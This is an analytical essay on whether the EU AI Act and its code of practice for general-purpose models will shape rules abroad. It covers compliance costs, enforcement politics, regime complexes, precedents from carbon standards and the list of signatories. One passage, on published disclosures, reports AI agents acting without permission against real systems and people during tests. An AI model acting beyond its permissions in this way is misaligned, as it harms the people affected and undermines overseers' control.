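The case is also less secure than the first row suggests because the costs of separate measures add up. If there were eight measures like the training filter, each with the same C and W, applying one worldwide would cost €30 million, far less than a second model. Applying all eight would cost €240 million. If a single European model could contain all eight and still cost about €200 million to keep separate, the company would save money by building it. Strict rules give the EU standards that could spread abroad, but if they cost too much to apply outside Europe, companies have a reason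 to build a separate European model.

When a company complies everywhere, the EU's rule may not be the reason. In the first row, the filter costs €70 million in total and earns nothing, so the company would not have used it without the rule. But Siegmann and Anderljung expected some customers to treat EU compliance as a sign that a product was trustworthy. If foreign customers' preference for the filtered model brought in an extra €50 million, W would be minus 50, and the filter would pay for itself even without the Act. The company would then sell the same model everywhere with or without the code, though it might well mention the code when it did so.

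The company's fourth option is to stay in Europe and ignore the rule. Suppose it has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, which makes the maximum fine €300 million, and it sees a one in five chance of paying it. Its expected fine is €60 million, €10 million less than the cost of complying everywhere. Papadatos also worried that companies which already spend far more than they earn might treat fines as a manageable cost of doing business. Losing access to the market would be a more serious threat to such a company, because it puts the whole €600 million at risk.

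### Recent defenders and the evidence they need

Papadatos expected in July 2025 that companies operating worldwide might find it easier to apply the code everywhere than to run separate processes. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, offers some supporting data from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of the companies that cited the AI Act in their public disclosures were headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States.

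The article attributes this to access to the single market, the law's reach over foreign firms and the size of its fines. It adds that separate systems of AI governance may be too complicated and legally risky for a global company, which would find it safer to use the strictest rules as its benchmark. This is the non-divisibility argument applied to a company's internal procedures instead of its models. It is plausible for procedures, because employees find it easier to learn one way of working than two. But the article overstates the pressure on model developers by citing fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, since fines for those developers are capped at 3 per cent.

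The survey only modestly supports the view that the code sets a baseline. It covers the Act as a whole and many kinds of companies, few of which develop frontier models. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reported that nearly half of the companies citing the Act had no legal obligation to follow it, but a foreign headquarters doesn't by itself exempt a company, since the Act also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU. A company may also mention a law without changing its conduct, and the Brussels Times article itself distinguishes influence from impact.

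*Intelligence artificielle*, a November 2026 article in We Demain, argues that the Act could repeat the GDPR's worldwide influence. It cites a separate, voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which almost 190 organisations have joined, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Siegmann and Anderljung had seen a modest chance that such labels would spread, because a company that removed them in other countries might look dishonest. But labels are cheap, so a company's willingness to add them is weak evidence that it would accept the more expensive demands of the general-purpose code's safety chapter.

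Anyone can check in the code's text that its safety measures mostly concern the model, but the other premises need evidence from the companies. Outsiders would have to know whether developers supply the same model in Europe and elsewhere, how much profit they would lose by leaving Europe, and how W compares with D for each important measure. Developers rarely publish such figures, so researchers must mostly infer the costs from what the companies do.

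The timing of changes can help show whether the code caused them. In August 2025, Campos guessed that signatories would have to fulfil about three quarters of the safety commitments by mid-2026, and expected visible changes at companies that had previously done little. But a change that arrived on schedule could still have another cause, such as a new American law or a developer's own alarm at what its models could do. A convincing example would be a costly safeguard that a developer introduced because of the code and then kept in the version it sells outside Europe.

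## The case that the EU's reach is limited

Sceptics doubt that anyone will find many safeguards of that kind. Some think developers can satisfy the Commission with paperwork that makes no difference to customers elsewhere. Others expect the Commission to give way when American companies and their government resist. Still others think the Act fits the EU's own institutions too closely to work as a model for other countries. These arguments are independent of one another. Developers might confine their compliance to Europe even if the Commission enforced the Act perfectly, and the Act could spread everywhere and still be a poor model for other countries.

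### Paperwork can stay in Europe

The GDPR gives people a right to have a company delete their data, so the company must be able to find that data in all its systems. Once it has rebuilt its databases to do this, it has little reason to keep the old ones running for Americans. By contrast, a model developer could in principle do much of what the AI Act requires without changing its model. It would write a safety framework, fill in a documentation form and send the AI Office a model report, and customers outside Europe would get the same model they would have had without the Act.

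This example uses invented figures for one company to compare the cost of applying each of three duties everywhere with the cost of applying it only in Europe.

| Duty | Extra cost of applying it worldwide | Cost of confining it to Europe | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete personal data on request | €20 million | €80 million | Worldwide |
| Write a model report | €5 million | €100,000 | Europe only |
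| Tell users that a chatbot is an AI system | €10,000 | €50,000 | Worldwide |

A company that offered the right of deletion only in Europe would have to run a second set of databases. But the model report is a separate file from the start, so the company can confine it to Europe just by controlling who can read it. Adapting the report for ten other countries would cost fifty times as much as controlling access, at half a million euros per country for lawyers, editing and answering officials' questions.

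The last row shows that a rule that is easy to follow can still spread. Alex Engler predicted this for chatbot notices in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* in 2022, when the Act was still a draft. Adding a notice to a website is trivial, and few companies would build a separate chatbot for Europeans to avoid showing the notice elsewhere. The report, by contrast, stays in Europe because it is not part of the product.

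Joel Christoph, who researches AI oversight at Harvard, writes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026) that a developer's compliance team can prepare a package for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere can also interpret and accept. Christoph wants the EU to make the second option easier, but finds that a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore could not reuse an evaluation written for the AI Office as it stands, because nobody has agreed on common methods. If the AI Office accepts reports in any format, Christoph argues, other governments will design their own templates, the same team may have to prepare five packages, and Europe's system could become expensive and isolated.

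The best reply is that frontier models are an exception, because the testing, training and security work described in the documents is much harder to confine to Europe. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) accepts much of this, though it is otherwise critical of exporting the Act. It points out that most AI products rely on components from a few large developers, and that even those developers might find a separate European version of their infrastructure too expensive.

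However, a developer can separate its markets without building a second model by releasing the same model at different times. The model report is due when the model goes on sale in the EU. A company could therefore launch in the United States in March, finish its European tests and report over the spring, and launch in Europe in June. Some of the code's duties begin before the European launch, but Americans would have used the model for three months before the European assessment was complete.

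Developers sometimes hold models back from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 per cent for the UK (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). The GDPR accounted for most of the regulatory delays, and the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

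These results partly support both sides. Developers released roughly nine in ten models without a European delay, as one would expect if they normally build one product for everybody. But the GDPR, the standard example of a rule that companies follow worldwide, also led them to treat Europe as a separate market. The study ended before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's model rules, so it can't show how developers will schedule releases now.

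The code's paperwork would have influence outside the EU if a regulator in, say, Canada began accepting the model reports developers write for the AI Office instead of requiring its own, or if developers routinely sent it those reports without being legally required to. A regulator is more likely to accept them where governments want similar documents. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that California requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework, and that New York has an almost identical law. A company might well write one framework for the EU, California and New York, but it would then be hard to credit the EU.

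### Whether the Commission can hold its position

According to the political argument against the EU's influence, developers have good grounds to expect the EU to postpone or soften its rules. A developer that expects this has little reason to rebuild anything to comply with them, in Europe or elsewhere.

Parts of the Act have gone badly. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the Commission missed its legal deadline of February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and that the technical standards were well past their original delivery dates. Lawmakers then postponed the high-risk duties. A foreign company that had spent heavily to meet the first deadline would have done better to wait, and it may be slower to prepare for the next one.

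Enforcement against American developers also carries a risk for Europe. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, says that the three big American cloud companies hold roughly 70 per cent of the European market and that Europe spends an estimated €264 billion a year on American technology. It compares the Europeans to tenants trying to enforce rules against their landlords. If the Commission restricted a leading American model, European firms that had built products on it would be among the first to suffer, and they would complain to their governments.

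The American government can also retaliate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*.

Public attention is perhaps the most important part of this argument. For a long time, EU product rules mainly interested specialists and the companies that had to follow them, so a manufacturer could adopt a European chemicals standard worldwide without anyone treating it as a national defeat. AI is now too prominent for companies to comply so quietly. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the Act burdens American firms disproportionately and could weaken the United States in its competition with China. Once enough people see compliance this way, a developer that dislikes a request from the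 AI Office, such as one for a missing test result, can ask Washington for help. The Commission must then decide whether enforcing the request is worth a trade dispute.

Defenders of the EU can answer that most of the failures so far concern high-risk products. The rules for general-purpose models were not postponed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised in the autumn to keep enforcing the rules despite American resistance. It also covers criticism in Europe of how slowly the Commission was moving and how few resources it had given the work. Uuk later reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

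American companies also depend on Europe. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025) lists Europe's position as the world's largest importer of digital services among the main sources of its influence. The €264 billion that makes Europe look dependent is also income that American companies would hate to lose. This makes a complete break unlikely, but it doesn't show which side would concede in a dispute over a single model. The Commission might keep every American developer in the European market by never imposing expensive requirements.

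If the political argument is right, the Commission should avoid any decision that would seriously harm a leading American developer's business. A large fine, or an order to restrict a model, would refute the argument if the Commission kept the decision in force over American objections. Questions and requests for information are weaker evidence against it because they demand little of either side. A settlement would count against it only if the company agreed to something it had not already planned to do.

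### A law built for Europe

Engler went through the draft law provision by provision and expected each to have a different degree of influence abroad. Foreign manufacturers of medical devices or industrial machines would probably follow the AI rules everywhere, because a single production line is cheaper than two. But the EU would not write those rules alone. European standards bodies work closely with international ones, so foreign companies and governments would help decide what the standards required.

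For software that affects people's jobs or credit, Engler expected the Act's influence outside Europe to depend on how the product was built. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users, so separating the European part would be difficult. A firm that builds a new résumé-screening model for each employer could easily follow the Act for its European clients and ignore the most expensive duties for the others. Firms seemed especially likely to limit human oversight and quality management to Europe. Engler concluded that the Act would have only a limited Brussels effect, and that passing it quickly to set a global standard was misguided.

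This forecast does not cover general-purpose models, but Engler's distinction suggests that they are more exposed to European rules than most AI products. A chatbot that runs on one model worldwide resembles LinkedIn, while a version adapted for one bank in Chicago resembles the résumé software. Engler's reasoning would be wrong about models if developers began to maintain separate regional versions of their main models, or wrong about local software if vendors applied the Act's costly duties to clients with no connection to Europe.

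Almada and Radu, by contrast, expect the Act to spread, at least for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but worry that its product safety approach will spread with it. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and they have not given it a general power to pass laws protecting fundamental rights. Lawmakers therefore based the Act on the EU's authority over the single market and borrowed their methods from product safety.

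Almada and Radu argue that the AI Act's methods, which draw on product safety, can miss cumulative harms and aspects of rights that nobody can express in software. Product safety defines risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity, which works reasonably well for a heater that may catch fire. It would work less well if a thousand employers used recruitment software that slightly lowered the scores of applicants from one poor district. The harm from each decision would be small and hard to measure with confidence, but together the decisions may shut people in that district out of work. Almada and Radu also object that much of the work of turning legal rights into technical requirements is done by the companies themselves and by private standards bodies, which seldom open their discussions to the public.

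"The Brussels Side-Effect" (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues that the spread of the AI Act abroad could weaken some of the values the law was meant to promote. Companies and customers outside Europe may assume that a product which meets European standards also respects people's rights, and developers may then neglect whatever the standards fail to measure. Governments with little technical expertise may also copy the Act's gaps, including those that stem from limits on the EU's powers that don't apply to them.

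Almada and Radu saw this danger in negotiations at the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states that was drafting a treaty on AI and human rights. The treaty could have covered what the Act left out. But in November 2022 the EU's governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for the Union, with the aim of keeping the treaty consistent with the Act.

The objection applies less to the weapons and cyberattacks that every signatory must assess, because the methods of product safety suit these risks better than they suit discrimination. Even so, the probabilities of these risks are still very uncertain. Companies may leave discrimination out of their assessments if they give reasons, so a country that copied only the safety chapter could end up with detailed rules on biological weapons and very little on biased decisions.

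A country can adopt European-style testing and still keep its equality law, its courts and its constitution. Almada and Radu think the problem is less likely to arise from foreign legislation than from companies' own practice. The Act also hasn't crowded out every alternative. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that Switzerland has decided against replicating the Act and plans to implement the Council of Europe's treaty through changes to its existing laws. The side effect is small if regulators in countries that copy the Act still pursue rights violations by products that meet its standards, but Almada and Radu were right if those regulators start dismissing complaints because a product has the right certificate.

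Some features of the Act may also be hard to reproduce. Almada, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, points to its reliance on EU institutions and its tailoring to European political compromises. The code, for example, presumes an AI Office whose staff can read a model report and challenge it. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", a hard legal shell around softer technical standards, and concludes that it is not well designed for export. This is a serious obstacle for small countries, but not an insurmountable one. The GDPR also needs specialised regulators, and countries such as Brazil created them.

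Even an exact copy of the EU's rules would leave important areas uncovered. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, an exemption that the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) calls a "blind spot" in the EU's claim to set global standards. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, also considers open models from China less robustly protected and harder for Western regulators to reach. A laboratory that gives its model away may earn almost nothing in Europe, so it has little to lose if it is shut out of the European market, and the AI Office cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

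### The claim that few countries have followed

Anda Bologa's CEPA article found few governments willing to imitate the Act. Peru had passed similar laws, while similar bills were moving slowly in Canada and Brazil. Even South Korea, which borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency, required no outside audit and capped fines at about €21,000. The article attributes the lack of interest partly to the Act's complexity, since it combines product checks, tests for effects on rights and voluntary codes in one statute. Companies also bear its costs before they have launched anything, while many governments see more benefit than danger in AI.

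Some critics of the EU assume that it has a good deal more influence than Bologa found. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) lists the Act among the European rules that foreign governments increasingly feel compelled to follow, and calls the practice "regulatory imperialism". In *The Real "Brussels Effect" and Responsible Global Use of AI*, Burns (2024) feared that loopholes in the Act could help spread dangerous AI and damage democracy in poorer countries.

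CEPA's claim needs testing against newer laws, and specifically on the Act's duties for model developers. The claim covers the whole Act, most of which deals with products, and a government could reject the product rules but still copy those duties. A binding law that repeats the Act's definitions or the code's measures would be better evidence against CEPA than similarity alone, which would not refute the claim. So would a record of legislators saying they had used those definitions or measures.

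Bologa also conceded that this could change. After a single widely reported AI disaster, politicians might want a law they could adopt quickly, and the Act would be available. Or a few large developers might build a single version of their models to European specifications, and the Act would then reach the companies that use those models even if no foreign parliament copied it.

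## The case that the EU is a reference point among several regulators

Those who hold the middle view expect other countries to adopt mostly pieces of the Act and the code. A Canadian official drafting rules for advanced AI, for example, could borrow the EU's deadlines for reporting incidents, choose a different compute threshold and ignore the rest. The EU would then be one of several regulators that consult and sometimes improve on each other's work. It could make AI rules somewhat more consistent across jurisdictions without others adopting all of its own.

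### Crum's experimentalist reading

Crum argues that the Act's influence abroad fits the theory of experimentalist governance better than it fits the Brussels effect. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed the theory to describe how independent jurisdictions handle a common problem when none of them knows what works and none is in charge. They share broad goals, such as safety and innovation, but each chooses its own methods. They report and compare results, copy what seems to suit them and revise their rules. Crum places the two theories on one spectrum, with the Brussels effect at the end where everyone accepts the EU as the rule-setter.

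Part of the argument is that regulators have more reason to watch one another on AI than they did on privacy. The EU could build on decades of privacy law when it wrote the GDPR, but regulators are much less certain what harm AI will do or how to prevent it. Companies also want some regulation, because they cannot on their own persuade customers to trust AI. Crum expects the AI market to be more fragmented than the market for social networks, where users stay because their friends are there. Customers can switch AI models fairly easily, software firms can adapt their products for each country, and governments that buy AI can set their own terms.

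Crum also finds the Act unusually open-ended. It mostly prescribes procedures. National authorities supervise high-risk products while the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so either approach may eventually dominate. Companies and experts who help write codes of practice bring in experience from outside Europe. Fines come only after a long exchange in which a company can answer objections and correct its conduct. Crum thinks other countries would find such a law hard to copy because the EU is still working out what it means.

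The argument about the market is weaker for frontier models than for the products built on them. Crum's examples of divisible AI include phone apps, cars and medical devices, but adapting a frontier model's training data to each country would cost more than adapting those products. A year after Crum wrote, Schwab and colleagues found that a small number of developers made the most consequential decisions about general-purpose models. The legal argument is stronger, since the code lets companies set their own risk tiers and the AI Office must review the code regularly. But some of the code's provisions, such as the two-day deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, are exact enough for another government to copy word for word.

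### Overlapping rules without a hierarchy

Scholars of international relations call this kind of patchwork a regime complex. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term for a set of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" that govern one issue. At least five international arrangements dealt with the ownership of seeds and plant genes, including a trade agreement that protected patents and a biodiversity treaty that promoted sharing the profits. Governments had not agreed which arrangement should prevail in a conflict.

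Raustiala and Victor expected existing rules to constrain later ones, which would favour the EU as an early legislator. But they also expected governments to use whichever forum suited them best, so a government that dislikes the EU's approach can turn to another forum. They thought that where rules conflict, governments would often agree on vague wording and settle the details in practice.

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, saw advantages in such an arrangement when interests differ and nobody is sure what will work. Governments can adopt different rules for different problems and change one part without renegotiating everything. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) made a similar case for AI, calling attempts to consolidate AI governance premature. But Keohane and Victor also warned that fragmented institutions could produce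 gridlock or a race to the bottom. They proposed judging a regime complex by whether its rules are compatible, clear, effective, accountable, politically durable and consistent with science. The climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008 did badly on all six criteria.

AI is governed by overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy among them. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) described this arrangement as a weak regime complex and wanted to strengthen it. The EU stands out among these institutions because its rules have legal force. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 documents from bodies including the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The AI Act was the only regulation among the 13. The Council of Europe has an AI treaty, but no signatory had ratified it by March 2026.

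The EU is a more attractive reference point for some governments than for others. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen international arrangements by their priorities and by how much working machinery they had. The AI Act scored highest for machinery, with five out of five, and lay furthest towards rights and safety. WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025, lay at the opposite end, towards sovereignty and development. It would admit any state without a test of shared values, but it scored only one point for machinery. A government concerned mainly with access to AI may find China's proposal more relevant than a European form for reporting risks, even if WAICO can't yet do much.

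### How carbon standards formed around the Kyoto Protocol

The best precedent for a public rule giving order to private ones comes from climate policy. Green's *Order out of Chaos* (2013) examines 30 standards that companies and non-profits created for measuring greenhouse gas emissions in more than one country. About three quarters dated from 2005 to 2009, after the Kyoto Protocol, the UN treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, came into force.

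Green read the organisations' websites and technical documents, surveyed them by email and interviewed five of them to find out which standards recognised which others. Green counted a standard as recognising another if it accepted the other's credits or used its rules. The original 30 standards and the others they recognised formed a network of 41.

The Clean Development Mechanism was at its centre. This part of the Kyoto Protocol let rich countries meet their emissions targets partly by paying for projects in poorer ones. About 37.5 per cent of all the standards recognised the mechanism's rules, as did 79 per cent of the standards for offsets, which are credits for emissions avoided elsewhere.

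Green gives two reasons. Firms that bought credits voluntarily preferred ones that looked likely to count towards legal requirements they might later face. Standard-setters associated themselves with respected rules to show that they were more reliable than their many competitors. Green thought the mechanism's methods might outlast the treaty because private organisations had built them into their own standards. A developer could have similar reasons to match its voluntary safety policy to the code if it expected other countries to pass similar laws or its customers to doubt its promises.

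But binding force did not by itself attract recognition. The EU's emissions trading scheme was binding and well established, yet only one other standard in the network recognised it. Green argues that nobody needed to hedge against rules whose future was already clear. The mechanism also offered methods that other offset standards could reuse, which may have mattered as much. This suggests that useful templates and test methods could attract more followers to the code than the threat of an EU fine.

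Recognition is also weak evidence that the rules work. Keohane and Victor cite studies suggesting that perhaps two thirds or more of the mechanism's credits did not represent real emissions cuts. A private standard that accepted those credits took on the same flaw. Similarly, if the code lets companies set lax risk thresholds, governments that borrow its procedures could end up allowing them too.

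The comparison with AI is loose in one important respect, because AI developers have nothing quite like a carbon credit. Buyers of credits had money at stake in whether another scheme would accept them. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model report that several governments accepted, so that the developer didn't have to write a new one for each.

### Four ways binding rules could discipline voluntary ones

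Companies could break their Seoul promises without penalty, but a company that signed the EU code and then abandoned its safety framework would still have to meet the binding duties behind the code. At least on paper, then, the law turns a pledge into a duty inside the EU. Any such effect outside the EU is conjecture, because the Commission could not object if the company dropped the same promise for a model it sold only in Brazil.

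Other governments can also make non-binding rules enforceable without the EU's help. Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of the 21 provisions in five sets of financial guidance as enforceable, although none of the guidance created a statutory duty. The regulators who wrote it already supervised the banks and other firms it covered.

The code could also have influence outside Europe by making companies disclose information that others can use. Signatories must tell the AI Office far more than they publish, so the evidence shows information reaching the AI Office, but anyone else's use of it is mostly conjecture. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that civil society groups lack the documents they would need to audit high-risk systems independently. Confidential model reports create much the same problem for general-purpose models. Even the AI Office may not hear of a near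 miss because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, the code leaves the company to judge whether the event seriously undermines its case that the model is safe.

Companies and public bodies can also publish useful information without a European duty to do so. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Any government could read those accounts, but spotting the same failure in several companies' models requires someone to combine their reports. Schwab and colleagues found no body with that job in the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

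There is partial evidence that the AI Act supplies a common vocabulary and template, but the same claim about the code is still conjecture. Researchers now use "general-purpose AI", an EU legal term, to compare countries, but three quarters of the binding instruments in Schwab and colleagues' sample do not define it. Of the 101 instruments they mapped, eight name the AI Act or the omnibus that amended it. Naming the Act is close to Green's test of recognition, but eight is a modest number, especially as the sample includes the EU, France and Germany. California's law defines reportable harms in categories with no direct counterpart in the EU's.

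Voluntary frameworks can also serve as reference points. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, use "anchor" for any instrument that others build on, binding or not. Participants at a meeting they describe thought the OECD's non-binding AI principles were among the closest to a universal anchor, and also cited the G7's voluntary reporting framework.

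Buyers, insurers and courts could use the code as a standard for judging AI developers without any new law, though in the code's case such uses are conjecture. A bank in Singapore could require its AI supplier to follow the code. An insurer could charge more to a developer that had no model report. An American judge deciding whether a developer had been careless could ask why it skipped a test that its competitors run.

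Japan offers the closest parallel for buyers, though it applies its own standard. Its 2026 guideline on government procurement creates no enforceable legal duty, but Schwab and colleagues found that its provisions read as requirements and that compliance comes through sourcing and bidding. A standard can also protect companies, since a developer that had followed the code while using a lenient threshold could cite the code in its defence.

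### When resemblance counts as influence

The middle view may be impossible to refute. On Crum's account, governments that learn from one another may converge on policies that work, or may keep different ones where their circumstances differ. If similar laws are evidence of learning and different laws are evidence of discretion, no law could count against the theory. Calling the EU a reference point risks the same mistake. Participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe worried about "anchor inflation", in which so many instruments count as anchors that the word stops being useful.

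This objection defeats any version of the view that relies on resemblance, but a stricter version that requires evidence of recognition can withstand it. Green looked for recognition in documents and asked the organisations about it. This method found many links to the Clean Development Mechanism but almost none to the EU's trading scheme, so it could have shown that the claim was false for the mechanism too.

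A fair test of the code's influence would require a change that came after the code, with either a reference to it or a borrowed detail too specific to be a coincidence. The change should also have no better explanation, such as an American law or the industry practice that the drafters drew on. The evidence would differ for each channel of influence.

| Channel | Evidence for the view | Evidence against it |
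|---|---|---|
| Pledge into duty | A developer keeps a costly promise worldwide and gives its EU commitments as the reason | Developers keep their promises in Europe and weaken them elsewhere |
| Information | A foreign regulator acts on a published summary or a finding the AI Office has shared | Foreign regulators rely only on their own tests and on voluntary disclosures |
| Vocabulary and template | A foreign reporting form reproduces the code's categories and cites them | New rules define their own categories or cite the OECD and the G7 |
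| Yardstick | A contract, an insurance policy or a judgment refers to the code | Buyers, insurers and courts consistently use other standards |

One failure would not settle the matter, but if the right-hand column described most new rules and company policies over several years, the EU would not be a reference point for other regulators.

Crum's theory predicts that regulators revise their rules in light of one another's results, which calls for a further test. If the first review of the code ignored experience abroad, and other governments showed no interest in how the code had worked, then regulators would be learning little from one another, however similar their rules looked. If the Commission instead rewrote the code mainly to match American or Asian rules, that would support Crum's theory, but the reference point would be outside the EU.

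## Who signed, and the case for refusing

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's list. They include most of the Western developers of frontier models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI from France. The other signatories include IBM, ServiceNow and Writer from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany; LINAGORA and Pleias from France; and Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb from Italy. Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta have also signed. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers have not signed any part of the code.

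The total of 21 signatories is a poor guide to how many companies follow the safety chapter. A company with no systemic-risk model can sign that chapter, and the European Commission then expects it to say which of its models it will apply the chapter to. The drafters thought the chapter would concern about five to fifteen companies, so many of the 21 probably have little to do under it yet. Which companies signed matters more than how many, and Meta is the most important Western company that has not.

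### The names that disappeared

The European Commission named 26 full signatories on 4 August 2025 and 28 in April 2026, but only 21 in August 2026.

| Date of the list | Full signatories | Joined since the previous date | Left since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | | |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
| August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |

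The Commission does not explain on the list why these organisations left. Only providers of general-purpose models, or companies that may become providers, can sign. Most of the departures came between April and August 2026, when the AI Office was about to gain the power to demand documents. Some organisations probably left because they had no general-purpose model to document, but this is a guess.

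No large developer left the code. Eighteen of the original 26 signatories were still listed in September 2026, including every frontier developer that had signed the whole code at the start. They could have left without penalty, and enforcement had begun, so their staying suggests that they still found the signature worth having, though it doesn't show that they liked the code.

### Signing under protest

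Google signed the code despite reservations. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, accepted that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, as Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. But he feared that the Act and the code would slow the development and use of AI in Europe. TechInformed lists the specific worries as departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

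The AI Office does not approve models before release, so the worry about approvals is partly misplaced. The code can still delay a launch, because the company must finish its own assessment first and may need outside evaluators to test the model. Google has a real interest in protecting its trade secrets. Officials have a duty of confidentiality, but a company has less control over an unredacted safety framework once someone else has a copy. The copyright complaint is close to xAI's.

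Microsoft's reservation was milder. Its vice-president for European government affairs said the company was signing to build trust in its models, but added that the Act "would benefit from simplification". He was criticising the law, which Microsoft would have to follow whether or not it signed the code.

Google signed the code and Meta refused, but they disagreed about it less than those decisions suggest. A company that already owes the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act gives up little by signing, and gets an easier way to prove compliance. Google's signature is therefore weak evidence that the code made it do anything new. According to MLex, the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. However, Meta kept its access to the European market after refusing.

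### Meta's objection, measure by measure

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code. Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Kaplan thought Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also shared several European companies' fear that over-reach would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European firms hoping to build on them.

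Kaplan did not say which measures went too far. A critic could plausibly name these five.

| Measure in the code | Nearest provision in the Act |
|---|---|
| Qualified outside evaluators test the model, with some exceptions | Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation; the preamble mentions internal or independent external testing |
| A board committee, a monitoring executive and an audit function oversee systemic risk | Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce the risk; the preamble gives governance processes as an example |
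| The first incident report is due within two to 15 days | Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" |
| The company publishes summaries of its framework and model reports where necessary | Article 55 contains no duty to publish |
| The company takes steps against infringing outputs and names a contact for complaints | Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law |

The rules on outside evaluators, governance and incident deadlines spell out terms that lawmakers left open. "Without undue delay" has to mean some number of days, and a company that had to guess the number would face more legal uncertainty than one given a deadline. Lawmakers also expected the code to be more detailed than the law. Article 56 of the Act calls for codes that cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including measures and procedures for managing systemic risk.

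Public summaries are harder to defend as a mere explanation of the Act, because Article 55 requires reports to the authorities, not to the public. But the commitment is narrow, because the company initially decides whether publication is necessary. In the model report, a signatory also outlines its development plans for the next six months, which Article 55 does not mention either. A company could fairly describe both as additions to the Act, though neither would be much of a burden.

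The European Commission answers that the code "does not impose obligations" or extend existing ones. This is formally correct, since nobody has to sign. But it somewhat understates the code's effect, because the code is a benchmark even for companies that reject it. If Meta used no outside evaluators, for instance, the AI Office could ask what it did instead, even though Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators.

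People who worked on the text have claimed less for it than the Commission does. Wayne Cleghorn, a lawyer in the working group, told TechInformed that it was a "best effort starting point" and a consensus reached under time pressure. That would explain rough drafting and a few additions to the Act's requirements. But it is hard to find anything in the five measures that goes "far beyond" the Act, as Kaplan charged, and his case would be stronger if Meta had published a list of the provisions that do.

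Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is better founded. The code relies on words such as "adequate", following it doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act, and a company that signs and then falls short has broken a written commitment. A cautious lawyer might well advise against signing. But refusing leaves Meta with the Act's wording, which is shorter and vaguer, and with no method of compliance that the authorities have accepted in advance.

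Meta had another reason, which Kaplan did not mention, to avoid the safety chapter. In July 2025 its main models were the Llama family, whose weights anybody could download. A signatory may have to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but Meta could not withdraw copies on other people's computers or stop people from retraining them to ignore their safeguards. The chapter would therefore have been harder for Meta to follow than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which kept their leading models on their own servers. But refusing to sign did not remove the difficulty, because Article 55 also requires providers to reduce systemic risks.

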